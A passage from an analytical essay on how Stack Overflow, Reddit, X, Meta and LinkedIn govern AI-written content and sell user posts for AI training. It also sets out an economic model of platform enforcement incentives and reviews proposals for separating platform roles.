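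The ban was still in force in the July 2026 text of Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), and it now covers everything people post except their own profiles. According to the policy, ChatGPT's answers were wrong too often but looked right, and they took almost no effort to produce, while an expert had to read each one closely to find the mistake. Thousands of them had "effectively swamped" the volunteers. Moderators therefore act against the user instead of judging post by post, and they can suspend somebody whose AI-written answers would otherwise be acceptable.

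The first reason is weaker than it was. The policy still says that AI tools give correct answers so rarely that their answers are harmful, which was fair in 2022, but models have since become far better at programming. The effort of checking is a more durable argument, because an expert still has to read a plausible answer that nobody has tested. Anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can also ask the chatbot, so copying it onto the site adds little.

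The ban also disadvantages programmers who know the answer but write poor English, because it forbids them to use a chatbot even to reword their own writing.

### The strike over removals

On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people for AI-written posts. The order, which Stack Exchange (2023) later published, was based on a test of GPT detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. The company ran the detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, and they wrongly attributed 32% to AI. Counting a post as AI-written only when several detectors agreed cut the error rate to about 12%.

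Even a 12% false-positive rate is high when humans write most posts. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 answers and the detectors caught all of them. They would also flag about 108 of the 900 human answers, so slightly more than half of the flagged answers would be human-written.

The company also worried about bias against non-native English speakers. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions over AI as their share of activity on the sites would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. The company therefore told moderators to accept only a user's own admission as evidence of AI use, which included obvious slips such as pasting in ChatGPT's remark about when its training data ended. Moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting bad answers.

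Moderators replied that the test had measured the wrong thing. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that they said they relied mostly on their own experience of how AI answers read, not on detectors. One user pointed out that the gap between countries might only mean that people in some countries used ChatGPT more.

Both objections are sound, but they don't show that the moderators were accurate. The company knew how often detectors misjudged human posts, but not how often moderators did. Finding out would require giving moderators a mix of human and AI posts of known origin and counting their mistakes separately for native and non-native writers.

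The strike began on 5 June. Moderators stopped handling reports, and many ordinary users stopped posting and voting. By the following week, 113 of the network's 538 moderators had signed the strikers' open letter, DevClass reported. The strikers objected to the rule and to its secrecy, because the company had published a milder version and forbidden moderators to reveal the private one.

They soon also demanded that the company resume its data dump, a free copy of all the sites' public posts that researchers and offline libraries used. The company had released the dump for years but paused it in March, and said it wanted to prevent "misuse by organizations looking to profit from the work of our community". It was also preparing to charge for access to that work.

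Wu and colleagues argue that AI was more the trigger of the strike than its cause. They analysed 2,070 messages and interviewed 14 people, several of whom traced their distrust to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning. One former moderator thought the same dispute would not have led to a strike in 2015. The researchers recruited partly through a chat server that the strikers had set up, so the interviewees probably lean towards the strikers' side. Still, the strikers' demands support this view, since many of them concerned how the company makes rules.

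### The settlement

Three elected moderators negotiated with three company representatives for several weeks. The agreement of 2 August 2023 gave the strikers most of what they wanted:

- Moderators can again remove a post that shows one strong sign of AI authorship or several weaker ones.
- Company staff can't order moderators to act against users unless a public policy supports the order.
- Moderators get at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network.
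- The company promised to keep the data dump, the API and a public query tool free for the community.

Stack Exchange formally withdrew the May policy a few days later. It apologised to moderators who had read the policy as accusing them of racism.

The list of signs of AI use is secret, at the moderators' request, because people who knew them could avoid them. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the strike strengthened the site's disciplinary powers, partly through these confidential signs. A programmer who wrote every word of an answer can lose their account without learning what made it look AI-generated.

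Users suspended over suspected AI answers can appeal to company staff. Before the strike, staff usually upheld a suspension without asking the moderator about it. They now have to investigate complaints, and the moderator must be able to name the signs they relied on. The company also promised to test how well moderators recognise AI text, using a method rigorous enough to publish. If it published the results and the number of successful appeals by country, outsiders could see whether the false accusations it warned of in May 2023 had stopped.

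### The agreements with Google and OpenAI

On 29 February 2024 Stack Overflow (2024) announced an agreement with Google. Google's cloud assistant would retrieve answers from the site through a new product, OverflowAPI, while Stack Overflow would move its public site to Google's cloud and use Google's AI to approve posts faster. The agreement with OpenAI followed on 6 May and goes beyond retrieval. According to OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024), the site's content and its users' feedback will help improve OpenAI's models. Neither announcement gives a price.

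Stack Overflow's contributors have already given everyone permission to use their posts, so the company can't refuse a buyer permission as Reddit can. Earlier data dumps had also made millions of those posts available to anyone. The company can still sell orderly access to new posts as they appear, in a consistent format, with votes attached and without the risk that the site blocks the buyer's crawler. That access is worth paying for, especially for a company that wants answers about recently released software.

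This gives the company a reason to make the free data dump worse, since every delay to it makes the paid feed more attractive. The promise to keep the dump free therefore directly restrains the company. Contributors seem to have understood this. An interviewee in the study by Wu and colleagues said that many people did not object to the company charging commercial users, but considered it "a big violation" to cut off researchers.

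### The answers that users tried to remove

Some contributors objected to the OpenAI agreement and tried to remove their answers. The site did not let them delete popular answers, so several replaced the text with protest messages. One user said moderators restored the answers within an hour and suspended the user's account for seven days, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. The coverage relied largely on users' own reports, and the total number of suspensions does not appear to be public.

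The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reported that moderators said the posts were part of a collective work and could be deleted only in exceptional cases. An answer often includes other people's edits and corrections, and thousands of people may depend on it. Defacing answers would also have achieved little against OpenAI, because copies of the archive were already circulating and authors can't revoke a Creative Commons licence.

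Protesters also invoked the right to erasure under the GDPR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*. That right covers personal data, and a few lines of code contain little information about the person who wrote them. Removing the author's name might satisfy the law while leaving the answer online, but it would also remove the credit the author was owed.

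The suspensions protected readers and also kept the company's product intact. Contributors who were happy to help other programmers but not to help train ChatGPT had no way to express that choice.

### Whether credit survives training

OpenAI promised to credit the Stack Overflow community within ChatGPT. This is easy when ChatGPT retrieves an answer, because it can link to the original, where the reader can see who wrote it and whether later comments corrected it.

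After training, no link remains between what a model learned and the answers it learned from, so it can't name the person whose answer taught it to fix a particular error. OpenAI's promise also refers to the community, while the licence requires credit for the individual author. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that after 15 years of contributions "we are not even mentioned".

The licence may not help such contributors in court, because its conditions apply only where somebody needs permission under copyright law. If a court decides that training is fair use, a developer can train on the answers without crediting anyone. Otherwise, the licence would require developers to credit contributors and to put any adaptations under the same licence. The company could exempt a buyer from these conditions only if contributors had separately given it that power in the site's terms.

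### The company's own AI

In July 2023, during the strike, the company announced OverflowAI, a group of features that included a search tool to summarize and cite existing answers. It later used OpenAI's models to develop OverflowAI. In 2025 the company introduced AI Assist, a public chatbot that draws on the site's posts. It also sells Stack Internal, which supplies companies' own AI systems with their staff's knowledge, and Stack Data Licensing (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026).

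Stack Overflow can show programmers AI-written answers, but a volunteer who posts one risks suspension. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a summary in a separate tool does not join the archive, and volunteers don't have to check it before the next reader relies on it. But a wrong answer in either place can mislead the person who asked, and on the main site other users can at least vote it down.

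### The fall in questions

In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023 and 79% in 2025. Over the same period, programmers asked far fewer questions in public, but counting questions isn't enough to tell how much of the decline is due to AI. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, but activity on the site had already been declining.

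The main study of the effect, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, deals with this by comparing Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. It measures how much further posting fell on Stack Overflow than on those sites, a method called difference-in-differences. The extra fall averaged 16% and grew over time. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 put it at 25% within six months.

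The method assumes that all the sites would have followed similar trends without ChatGPT. Some people in Russia and China got access to ChatGPT anyway, which would make the estimate too low. Two other results support the idea that ChatGPT reduced posting. Posting fell most for the most widely used programming languages, where the models had more text to learn from. New posts also received about as many votes as before, so people had not merely stopped asking bad questions.

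*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), which covers questions from 2020 to 2025, found a similar pattern. The decline was concentrated in easier subjects on which the site already had a lot of data, while harder, less common subjects saw little decline.

By July 2026, Stack Overflow was getting only 1,304 new questions a month, down from about 207,000 in March 2014, according to *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu that used Stack Exchange's public query tool. ChatGPT can't account for all of that 99% drop, which the article also blames on strict moderation from 2014 onwards, when volunteers closed or voted down nearly half of new users' questions.

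In October 2026, the company replied that such reports "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of knowledge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). That is true of the existing archive. But when a programmer solves a new problem in a private chat with an AI, other people can't find or correct the solution.

### Volunteers as guards, the company as seller

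Volunteers also ban AI in many Reddit forums, but Reddit sets the site-wide rules and did not ban AI-written text. On Stack Overflow, volunteers keep AI text out of the archive that the company sells access to. They get no share of the revenue, so money is an unlikely motive for enforcing the ban. But experienced contributors have another interest in it, because they gain status from a system that newcomers with chatbots could easily flood. The site's long history of turning newcomers away also suggests that its volunteers don't always judge them fairly.

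Stack Overflow markets its archive to AI developers as verified human knowledge, and the ban helps keep that description true. The company also needs new users, and mistaken suspensions drive them away. Its concern about false accusations in 2023 therefore served its business interests, but good evidence on AI detectors also supported that concern.

The company negotiated because the volunteers could stop work on a busy site. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that Stack Overflow's queues would fill up immediately if its moderators stopped, while smaller sites could cope for days. Some contributors have moved to Codidact, a non-profit alternative, but it remains small. A former moderator said of the attempt that "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." Stack Overflow now gets 1,304 questions a month, so a new strike would leave far fewer posts unattended, and the company could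 keep licensing the answers that volunteers wrote years ago.

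## What the cases share and what the platforms' incentives explain

Apart from the volunteers' part in Stack Overflow's rules, the cases have a good deal in common.

| Platform | Who buys or uses the posts | Outside AI it bars | Is its own AI exempt? | What turns a ban into permission | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google, OpenAI and other data customers | Crawlers without a contract; undisclosed bots | Yes, Reddit Answers | A data licence | Reddit |
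| X | Grok's maker, and partners that X chooses | Training by API developers; scrapers; AI reply bots without approval | Yes, by name for training | X's approval for reply bots; EU enforcement for researchers | X, which belongs to the same group as Grok |
| Facebook and Instagram | Meta | Scrapers; fake accounts | Yes, labelled AI characters | No published route | Nobody; Meta keeps the benefit |
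| WhatsApp | Meta, which uses chats with its own assistant | General-purpose AI assistants in most countries | Yes, Meta AI | Orders from competition authorities; in some places a fee | Meta, where it can charge |
| Stack Overflow | Google, OpenAI, and anyone under the open licence | AI-written posts; for a time, OpenAI's crawler | Partly, because AI Assist is separate from the archive | A contract for data; nothing for AI-written posts | Stack Exchange, Inc. |

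No platform in the table pays users for the use of their posts in AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) quotes a 2024 TechCrunch complaint that "users aren't seeing a dime of the profits", which is still true.

Users also can't lift a ban on outside AI by consenting to its use. People who had chosen to message ChatGPT on WhatsApp lost access when Meta changed its terms. Contracts and authorities lift bans, and contracts also do so outside social platforms. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) counted 484 websites that stopped blocking OpenAI's GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licences with OpenAI, including Stack Exchange. If a block had protected users' privacy, the contract would then have to protect it instead.

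The pattern has exceptions. Reddit lets bots it considers useful run under an "App" label without buying a data licence. Companies cannot pay for an exemption from Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers. Facebook and Instagram publish no price for outsiders.

The table fits either the generous reading that platforms protect their users and also happen to earn money, or the reading that they protect users only when it is profitable. A small model of a platform's incentives shows where the two readings predict different behaviour.

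### A model of enforcement

Suppose a platform decides how much effort, e, to put into keeping undisclosed bots and machine-written posts off its site. The effort includes staff, detection software and checks on suspicious accounts. The platform picks the e that makes this sum as large as possible:

A(e) + L(h(e)) − C(e)

A is advertising income, h is the share of posts that people wrote, L is licence income and C is the cost of enforcement. Advertising income probably rises with effort at first, because advertisers don't want to pay to reach software. It may fall beyond some point, because checks put off real people and because AI-written posts can keep people scrolling.

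At the best level of effort, a little more of it would bring in exactly what it costs:

A′(e) + L′(h) × h′(e) = C′(e)

A prime marks a quantity's rate of change. Without a licence the middle term is missing, and the platform stops at the effort e₀ where A′(e₀) = C′(e₀). With a licence, a little more effort earns an extra L′(h) × h′(e₀). If this product is positive, the platform puts in more effort than e₀, provided that each additional step earns less and costs more than the last. The increase is roughly the product divided by C″ − A″, which measures how quickly the net gain from further effort shrinks.

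So a licence raises enforcement only if enforcement raises the human share and the buyer pays more for a higher human share. Enforcement may not raise the human share if the platform's software drives away people it mistakes for bots. Under a flat annual fee, which is how the press has described Google's contract with Reddit, L′ is zero until renewal, when it becomes positive only if the buyer has measured the human share and cares about it.

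Harm to users appears nowhere in the formula. A bot that pretends to be a rape survivor can hurt the person who confides in it without changing A, L or C. Harm enters only if users leave because of it. Then advertising income also depends on the number of users, n, which falls as harm rises, and enforcement earns the platform something extra by keeping people there. How much depends on whether they have anywhere to go. Many X or Reddit users would have to leave behind the people they talk to, so a great deal of harm can cost the platform very few users. (A fine would also put harm into the sum, but only if somebody imposes it.)

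### An example with invented numbers

In this example, all the numbers are invented. Effort, e, runs from 0 to 1, and the human share, h, rises with it from 80% to 100%, so h = 0.8 + 0.2e. In millions of dollars a year, advertising brings in 1,000 + 40e − 20e² and enforcement costs 60e².

Without a licence, the platform stops at an effort (e) of 0.25, where 40 − 40e equals 120e. The table shows what happens when the conditions change.

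| Situation (invented numbers) | Effort | Human share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | 0.25 | 85% |
| Flat licence fee of any size | 0.25 | 85% |
| Fee of $60 million multiplied by the human share | 0.325 | 86.5% |
| Fee of $60 million, payable only if the human share is at least 90% | 0.5 | 90% |
| No licence, but each dollar of harm to users costs the platform 20 cents in advertising | 0.375 | 87.5% |
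| The platform bears all of the harm to users | 0.875 | 97.5% |

The last two rows assume that bots do $100 million of harm at zero effort, falling steadily to nothing at full effort.

The form of the contract matters more here than the amount. The proportional fee barely changes the platform's effort, because one more percentage point of human posts earns it only $600,000. The fee with a minimum raises effort much more, although the buyer pays about the same. Raising effort from 0.25 to 0.5 leaves the platform $5 million worse off before licence income, but it will accept that loss to receive $60 million.

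Even then, the platform puts in much less effort than it would if it bore the harm itself, because the buyer set its minimum to get good data, not to protect anyone. The human share is also a crude measure of harm because it counts every post equally. A thousand machine-written comments about the weather lower it far more than one post by a fake trauma survivor, even though that post may do more harm.

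Pricing by use, which Reddit wanted from Google and OpenAI, would not necessarily help. A platform that earns money each time a chatbot draws on one of its posts also earns money when that post is a planted review of a hearing aid. The buyer might eventually notice and pay less, but in the short run such a contract would reward the platform for posts that chatbots often quote, whoever wrote them.

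### When the platform trains its own model

X's owner and Meta build their own models, so for them V, the value of the posts to the platform's own AI, replaces the licence income L. Like L, V depends on the human share, but it also depends on exclusivity, because the posts are worth more if competitors can't train on them.

This changes when AI companies can pay for access. If a platform only sells data, it blocks scrapers to make AI companies pay, then admits those that do. A platform with its own model will admit a competitor only if the fee exceeds what it loses by sharing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that exclusive posts add $500 million a year to the value of the platform's model and shared posts add $350 million. The platform would refuse any offer below $150 million a year, including one that matched the $60 million a year Google reportedly pays Reddit.

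X's history fits this, because X banned API developers from training on its posts soon after an AI company bought the platform. Reddit has an AI search tool, Reddit Answers, but kept selling its posts, perhaps because the tool runs on Google's model, so Reddit has no large model of its own to protect. These are only two cases, though, and X can still sell to partners it chooses.

The same reasoning applies to WhatsApp, with users in place of posts. Meta would want a fee at least as large as the value of the users its own assistant might lose to a competitor. That fee could easily be more than any provider of a free chatbot can afford, which is how the European Commission described the charges of spring 2026.

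Owning the model also weakens the platform's reason to remove bots. Training needs a high share of human posts in the training set, and the platform can raise that share without removing anything from users' feeds. It knows which accounts post at inhuman speed or log in from a server farm, and it can leave their posts out when it trains. Lena, the invented hearing-aid user, would still see them. A platform that sells data could also filter out these posts before selling it. But this would be harder if the buyer's chatbot links to live discussions, where anyone who clicks can see the bot posts.

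The platform's own AI poses no such problem, because the platform has logs of everything its assistant wrote and can keep that text out of training. Other companies' output is hard to recognise. Under the formula, the platform therefore has a reason to restrict outside AI but not its own, even if both do the same harm to users. The fourth column of the first table shows this pattern.

An owner that builds AI may also want to influence what people post. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists a post in which Elon Musk invited users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, and another in which he said he planned to replace X's recommendation system with a light version of Grok. Divisive replies could help train Grok while making X worse for the people who read them.

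### How much AI text the platforms carry

If licences lead to stricter enforcement, platforms that sell human conversation should carry less AI-written text than platforms that don't. Two companies that sell AI detectors have published figures based on posts that users of their browser extensions scrolled past. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) describes data from GPTZero, and *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) describes data from Pangram.

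| Platform | GPTZero, July–October 2026 | Pangram, April–July 2026 (items over 50 words) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | about 26% |
| Facebook | 25% | not measured |
| X | 13% | 10% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 4.4%, including partly AI-written items |
| YouTube | about 5% | not measured |

Pangram did not give an overall rate for LinkedIn, but the 26% follows from its other figures. LinkedIn supplied a third of the items and 62% of the AI text, and the average rate was 13.8%.

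Of these five platforms, Reddit earns the most from licences, and it is at or near the bottom in both sets of data. The ranking is probably right, because two different detectors agree on it. The levels are less certain, because the detectors differ on LinkedIn. People who install an AI detector may follow unusual accounts, and both detector companies benefit if the problem looks large.

Detector errors can also inflate estimates of AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for them by checking its detectors against labelled texts and against web pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed. Without the correction, its main detector found noticeably more AI text in those early years than could have existed. The vendors' figures for social media may be inflated in a similar way.

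The licences probably don't explain Reddit's position, because Reddit carried little AI text before it signed any. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) followed Medium, Quora and Reddit from January 2022 to July 2024 and found that Reddit's share of AI text rose after ChatGPT appeared but stayed below the others'. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), by La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, covered 51 large subreddits over 2022–2024 and found that AI text was marginal overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months. The study would have missed a lot, since it counted only comments of at least 250 tokens that its detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. Still, the early figures suggest that Reddit's volunteers and habits kept AI text down before Google paid for a licence.

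Spero also found that people wrote 98.1% of the replies on Reddit, but AI wrote 11.6% of the posts that start discussions, slightly more than on X. Reddit's defences are good at stopping accounts that send out replies in bulk, which are cheap to catch. Catching a person who pastes in one machine-written post a week is expensive. We would expect this result from the model, since a platform does the cheapest enforcement first and stops when the next step costs more than it earns.

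Reddit's rules fit an advertising incentive better than a licensing one, because Reddit checks whether a human is behind a suspicious account but allows AI-written text. Advertisers care whether an account belongs to a person who might buy something, while a company that wants human text for training cares who wrote the words. If licence income were driving Reddit's enforcement, Reddit would have a reason to police AI-written text as well. It may have held back because licences bring in only about 5% of its revenue, or equally because AI text is hard to recognise without accusing real people.

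LinkedIn is the case hardest to reconcile with the idea that platforms will police AI text out of self-interest. It offers members a button that helps them write posts with AI, and in 2026 it said it would show AI-written posts to fewer people. The AI-written share of posts still rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), which used GPTZero's data. The average for July to October was also 42%, so the rise may have levelled off. The data cover posts that people saw in their feeds, where LinkedIn's measure should have reduced the AI share.

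LinkedIn may have a good commercial reason not to try harder. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors for signs of AI writing, then compared posts by the same author, which rules out the possibility that popular people simply use more AI. The association doesn't prove that AI caused the engagement, since people may use AI for posts they care about more. La Cava and colleagues found that AI-written comments on Reddit did about as well as human ones. If AI text doesn't reduce engagement, removing it would bring in little advertising revenue, and A′ may be close to zero or even negative.

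Chaimanowong (2026) argues the other side in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*. In that model, AI produces too many posts on some subjects and too few on others, so what people can read gradually diverges from what they want, and the platform's income falls. This could happen too slowly for a study of individual posts to detect. An AI-written post can do well on LinkedIn even if a feed full of them drives readers away.

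Stack Overflow doesn't fit the formula well, because volunteers do most of the enforcement and the company doesn't decide alone how much effort goes into it. The prospect of selling access to the archive should also have led the company to favour strict enforcement in 2023, yet it restricted suspensions. Either it expected little income from data then, or it thought losing wrongly accused contributors would do more harm.

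### Whether AI text makes posts worth less to AI developers

The licence term matters only if buyers value human text more than machine-written text. One reason they might is model collapse, a gradual loss of quality when models train on the output of earlier models. A model reproduces common patterns in its training data better than rare ones. If the next model learns from its output, the rare patterns become rarer and small errors accumulate. After several rounds, the text loses variety and eventually stops making sense.

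Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect in experiments where each model trained mainly on the previous one's output, but Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original human data and adding the machine-written text to it. Developers also produce artificial training text on purpose, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems that software has checked. AI text from social platforms is less useful than this because nobody has checked it and the developer may not know that a machine wrote it.

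Human text is becoming scarcer, which gives buyers another reason to pay for it. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimate that about 24% of the pages crawlers can reach contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. It was 11.6% on the sites that other sites link to most and 27.5% on the least connected sites. An AI developer that wants recent human writing therefore gets less of it from random crawling each year, which should make a forum where people write 98% of the replies more valuable.

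No platform or buyer has published a price that depends on the share of text written by humans, so nobody outside the contracts knows how much more a higher share is worth to buyers. A clause that requires a minimum human share, or lets the buyer test samples and pay less if the share is too low, would be the clearest evidence that a licence gives the platform a reason to remove AI text. If the contracts have no such clause, the argument that licences protect human conversation depends entirely on platforms wanting buyers to renew.

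### Whether users leave

In the model, harm affects the platform's calculation when users leave or post less, so the results depend heavily on whether they do. No study appears to have isolated how Reddit's users responded to its licences. The closest evidence comes from Unsplash, a photo-sharing site that released 25,000 images for AI research in the summer of 2020. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024) found that contributors whose photos were in the release left more often than usual and uploaded about 40% less a month. The variety and novelty of their photos also fell, which makes new material less useful for training.

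That is a large response, even though there was no price or contract to object to. But photographers on Unsplash publish under their names and may earn a living from similar pictures, so they have more to lose than people who give advice on Reddit under pseudonyms. They can also move their portfolios to another site, which Reddit users can't do with a conversation.

The evidence from Reddit points to a weaker response. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) compared users of third-party Reddit apps before and after Reddit began charging for its API in 2023, and found that they made 16% fewer comments a day. Most kept commenting, even though losing an app they liked affected their daily lives more than a distant data sale would. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posting in communities where people ask for information rose in early 2024, around the time of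 Google's licence, and then gradually fell back. Much else changed in those months, so this doesn't show the licence's effect, but it gives no sign that users left en masse.

A platform can benefit in the short term when AI uses its posts, even if some of its users dislike that use. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) studied 105,012 subreddits around the launch of Google's AI Overviews in 2024 and found that these summaries raised daily comments by 12%. Reddit now reports falling visits from search, so the gain may not have lasted.

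People may also stay but write differently. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) examines what happens when organisations tell people that their behaviour will train AI and ask for consent. One effect it considers is that people who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the remaining data no longer represent everyone. If people with embarrassing illnesses are the first to stop posting about them, the platform loses some of its most valuable posts even if it keeps its users.

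### Why paying each person does not solve the problem

Economists have found a basic difficulty with the obvious remedy, which is to pay people for their data and let each decide whether the price is worth it. One person's data reveal things about other people, an effect economists call a data externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on somebody outside the transaction.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains this with two users whose information is correlated. Suppose they are Lena and her sister, whose family has a history of hearing loss, and the platform wants to predict whether each will need hearing aids. Leaked information about a person is measured by how much the data reduce the platform's prediction error. If a post by Lena reveals everything relevant about her, it leaks 1 unit. If only her sister posts, the platform still learns ρ² units about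 Lena, where ρ is the correlation between the sisters' information. Lena's own post then adds only 1 − ρ².

Suppose ρ is 0.95, the platform values each unit at $1, the sister values her privacy at 50 cents and Lena values hers at $3. If their information were unrelated, the sister would sell and Lena would refuse because the platform would not pay her $3, and that would be the right outcome for everyone.

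Because the sisters' information is correlated, the sister's post gives away about 90% of the information about Lena. Lena can protect only the remaining 10%, so she will sell for about 29 cents. Once Lena is selling, her sister is in the same position and will accept about 5 cents. The platform pays 34 cents for information worth $2 to it. The sisters lose privacy they value at $3.50, so they and the platform are together $1.50 worse off, even though both women agreed to the sale.

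The prices are low because Lena had little privacy left to protect, so they don't show that she cares little about it. Acemoglu and colleagues use this to question the common argument that people who give their data away for almost nothing don't mind doing so. In their model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) reaches a similar result for a company that buys data from many consumers and sells it to a merchant that uses it to set prices. The company has to compensate each consumer only for the harm her own disclosure does her. It pays nothing for what her data reveals about others, or for what theirs reveals about her. The gap between what the data is worth and what the company pays for it widens as the number of consumers grows, because each person adds less to the total. Removing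 names does not close the gap, and in the model the company often prefers anonymous data because it can sell what it has learned about the group without identifying anyone.

Reddit is an extreme case of a large group. Its archive holds billions of comments, so a model trained without Lena's would be practically the same. A payment based on what her comment adds would be close to zero, and so would a payment based on what she could keep private by refusing. Higher payments would not protect people who refuse, because they would persuade others to share more, and those posts would reveal more about the people who refused. Refusing doesn't prevent this. Meta's objection form, for example, does not by itself cover what Lena's sister wrote about her.

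Bergemann and colleagues stress that the spillover can help or harm other people, and they object that the price of the data measures neither effect. Lena's tip about cheap hearing aids, for example, may save a stranger a lot of money, whether the stranger reads it on Reddit or in a chatbot's answer. Individual payments can give users a share of the income, which may be fair, without making the platform's use of the posts any safer.

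Payment might weaken the one pressure that users have in the enforcement model. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace that sells creators' work alongside output from an AI trained on that work. If the marketplace doesn't pay for training data, it has to make sure that even its weaker creator sells enough to stay, or it would lose her data. If it does pay, she stays as a supplier of training data, and the marketplace no longer needs to protect her sales. In the model, it then raises the price of creators' work, and the AI takes all of her customers. The creators end up with more money, but buyers are worse off.

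The model suits stock-photo sites, where creators sell finished work, better than it suits Reddit, where most people post for free. It also assumes that a creator who leaves takes her data with her. A Reddit user who leaves can delete her posts but can't remove them from an AI model already trained on them, so Reddit has less to fear from her departure than the marketplace in the paper's model has from a creator's.

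## Proposals to separate the roles

A platform that paid users for their posts could still sell those posts, favour its own AI and keep other AI out. Several laws and proposals would limit which of these one company may do. As of early December 2026, no bill in the US or the EU appears to target companies that do all three. Lawmakers who wanted such a bill would have to borrow from rules for online shops, data brokers, phone makers and accountants.

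Structural separation bars a company from carrying on two particular activities at once. Functional separation allows both if the company keeps their staff, data and decisions apart. Legal separation falls between the two, because it puts the activities in different companies that may have the same owner. Lighter rules only limit how a company uses data and treats competitors. Lawmakers could also leave the business whole and have an outside body police other companies' AI.

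| Rule | Conflict between selling posts and deciding who may collect them | Conflict between running an AI and deciding which other AI to admit | Conflict between needing human posts and offering AI that replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | Remains | Removed, unless a contract restores it | Remains, because a platform can rent a model |
| Separate companies with one owner | Remains | Smaller, if the company that sells the data must treat all buyers alike | Remains |
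| Data walls and equal treatment | Remains | Smaller, but only at the largest platforms | Remains |
| An outside guard | Removed for the decisions the outsider makes | Removed for the decisions the outsider makes | Remains |

None of these rules removes the conflict in the last column. Even a platform with no AI of its own loses posts if the companies that buy its archive answer questions so well that people stop asking them on the platform.

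### Separate owners

In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued for bringing back structural separation, which US law once applied to railways, banks, television networks and telephone companies. She was writing about companies such as Amazon, which runs a marketplace and also sells in it. Such a company can discriminate against the businesses that depend on it, for example by ranking its own goods higher. It can also use what it learns from their sales to copy their best products.

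Khan argues mainly that separation is easier to enforce than a rule against discrimination. Such a rule requires a company to act against its own financial interest, so officials must pay to monitor whether it complies, and the company can look for ways round the rule. The rule may also stop the company from doing useful things or adapting to a changing market. Separation removes the reason to discriminate, so officials have less to watch. Khan suggests that the case for separation may get stronger as officials see less of what happens inside a company.

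That describes AI training well, since nobody outside X's group can see which posts went into Grok.

If a law made SpaceX choose between owning X and owning Grok's maker, X would no longer have a sister company to protect when it decided which AI reply bots to approve, and Grok's maker would need a data licence like any other developer. But X could still favour Grok by contract. If exclusive use of X's posts were worth an extra $150 million a year to Grok's maker, as in the earlier invented example, X would still turn away a competitor that offered $60 million.

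A split would therefore need a ban on exclusive licences. X would then gain by selling to every developer that could pay. This would help competition among AI companies, but more models would be trained on the posts of Lena, the invented hearing-aid user, and people who object to training would be worse off.

At Reddit, which owns no large AI developer, an ownership rule would change very little, and the company would keep all three roles.

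### The Ending Platform Monopolies Act

The *Ending Platform Monopolies Act*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have turned much of Khan's idea into law. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2021 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would have barred the owner of a very large platform from owning any other line of business that used the platform to sell or provide products or services. It would also have barred the owner from having any business that gave it both the incentive and the ability to favour its own products on the platform or disadvantage a competitor's. Owners would have had two years to comply before risking a fine based on their US revenue.

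The bill covered sites where users post content for each other, including social platforms, but only if they had at least 50 million monthly users in the US or 100,000 business users. The platform's owner also needed annual sales or a market value above $600 billion, and the platform had to be able to cut businesses off from their customers or from tools they need.

Meta would almost certainly qualify, while Reddit is far too small. X was too small when xAI bought it for $33 billion, but the financial test applies to the owner. SpaceX was worth about $1 trillion when it acquired xAI in 2026, according to press reports, so X might now qualify through its parent.

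The bill treats anyone who owns at least 25% of a company's stock as controlling it, so Musk could not have avoided the bill by owning X and Grok's maker as separate companies, as he did before March 2025. He would probably have had to reduce his stake in one of them.

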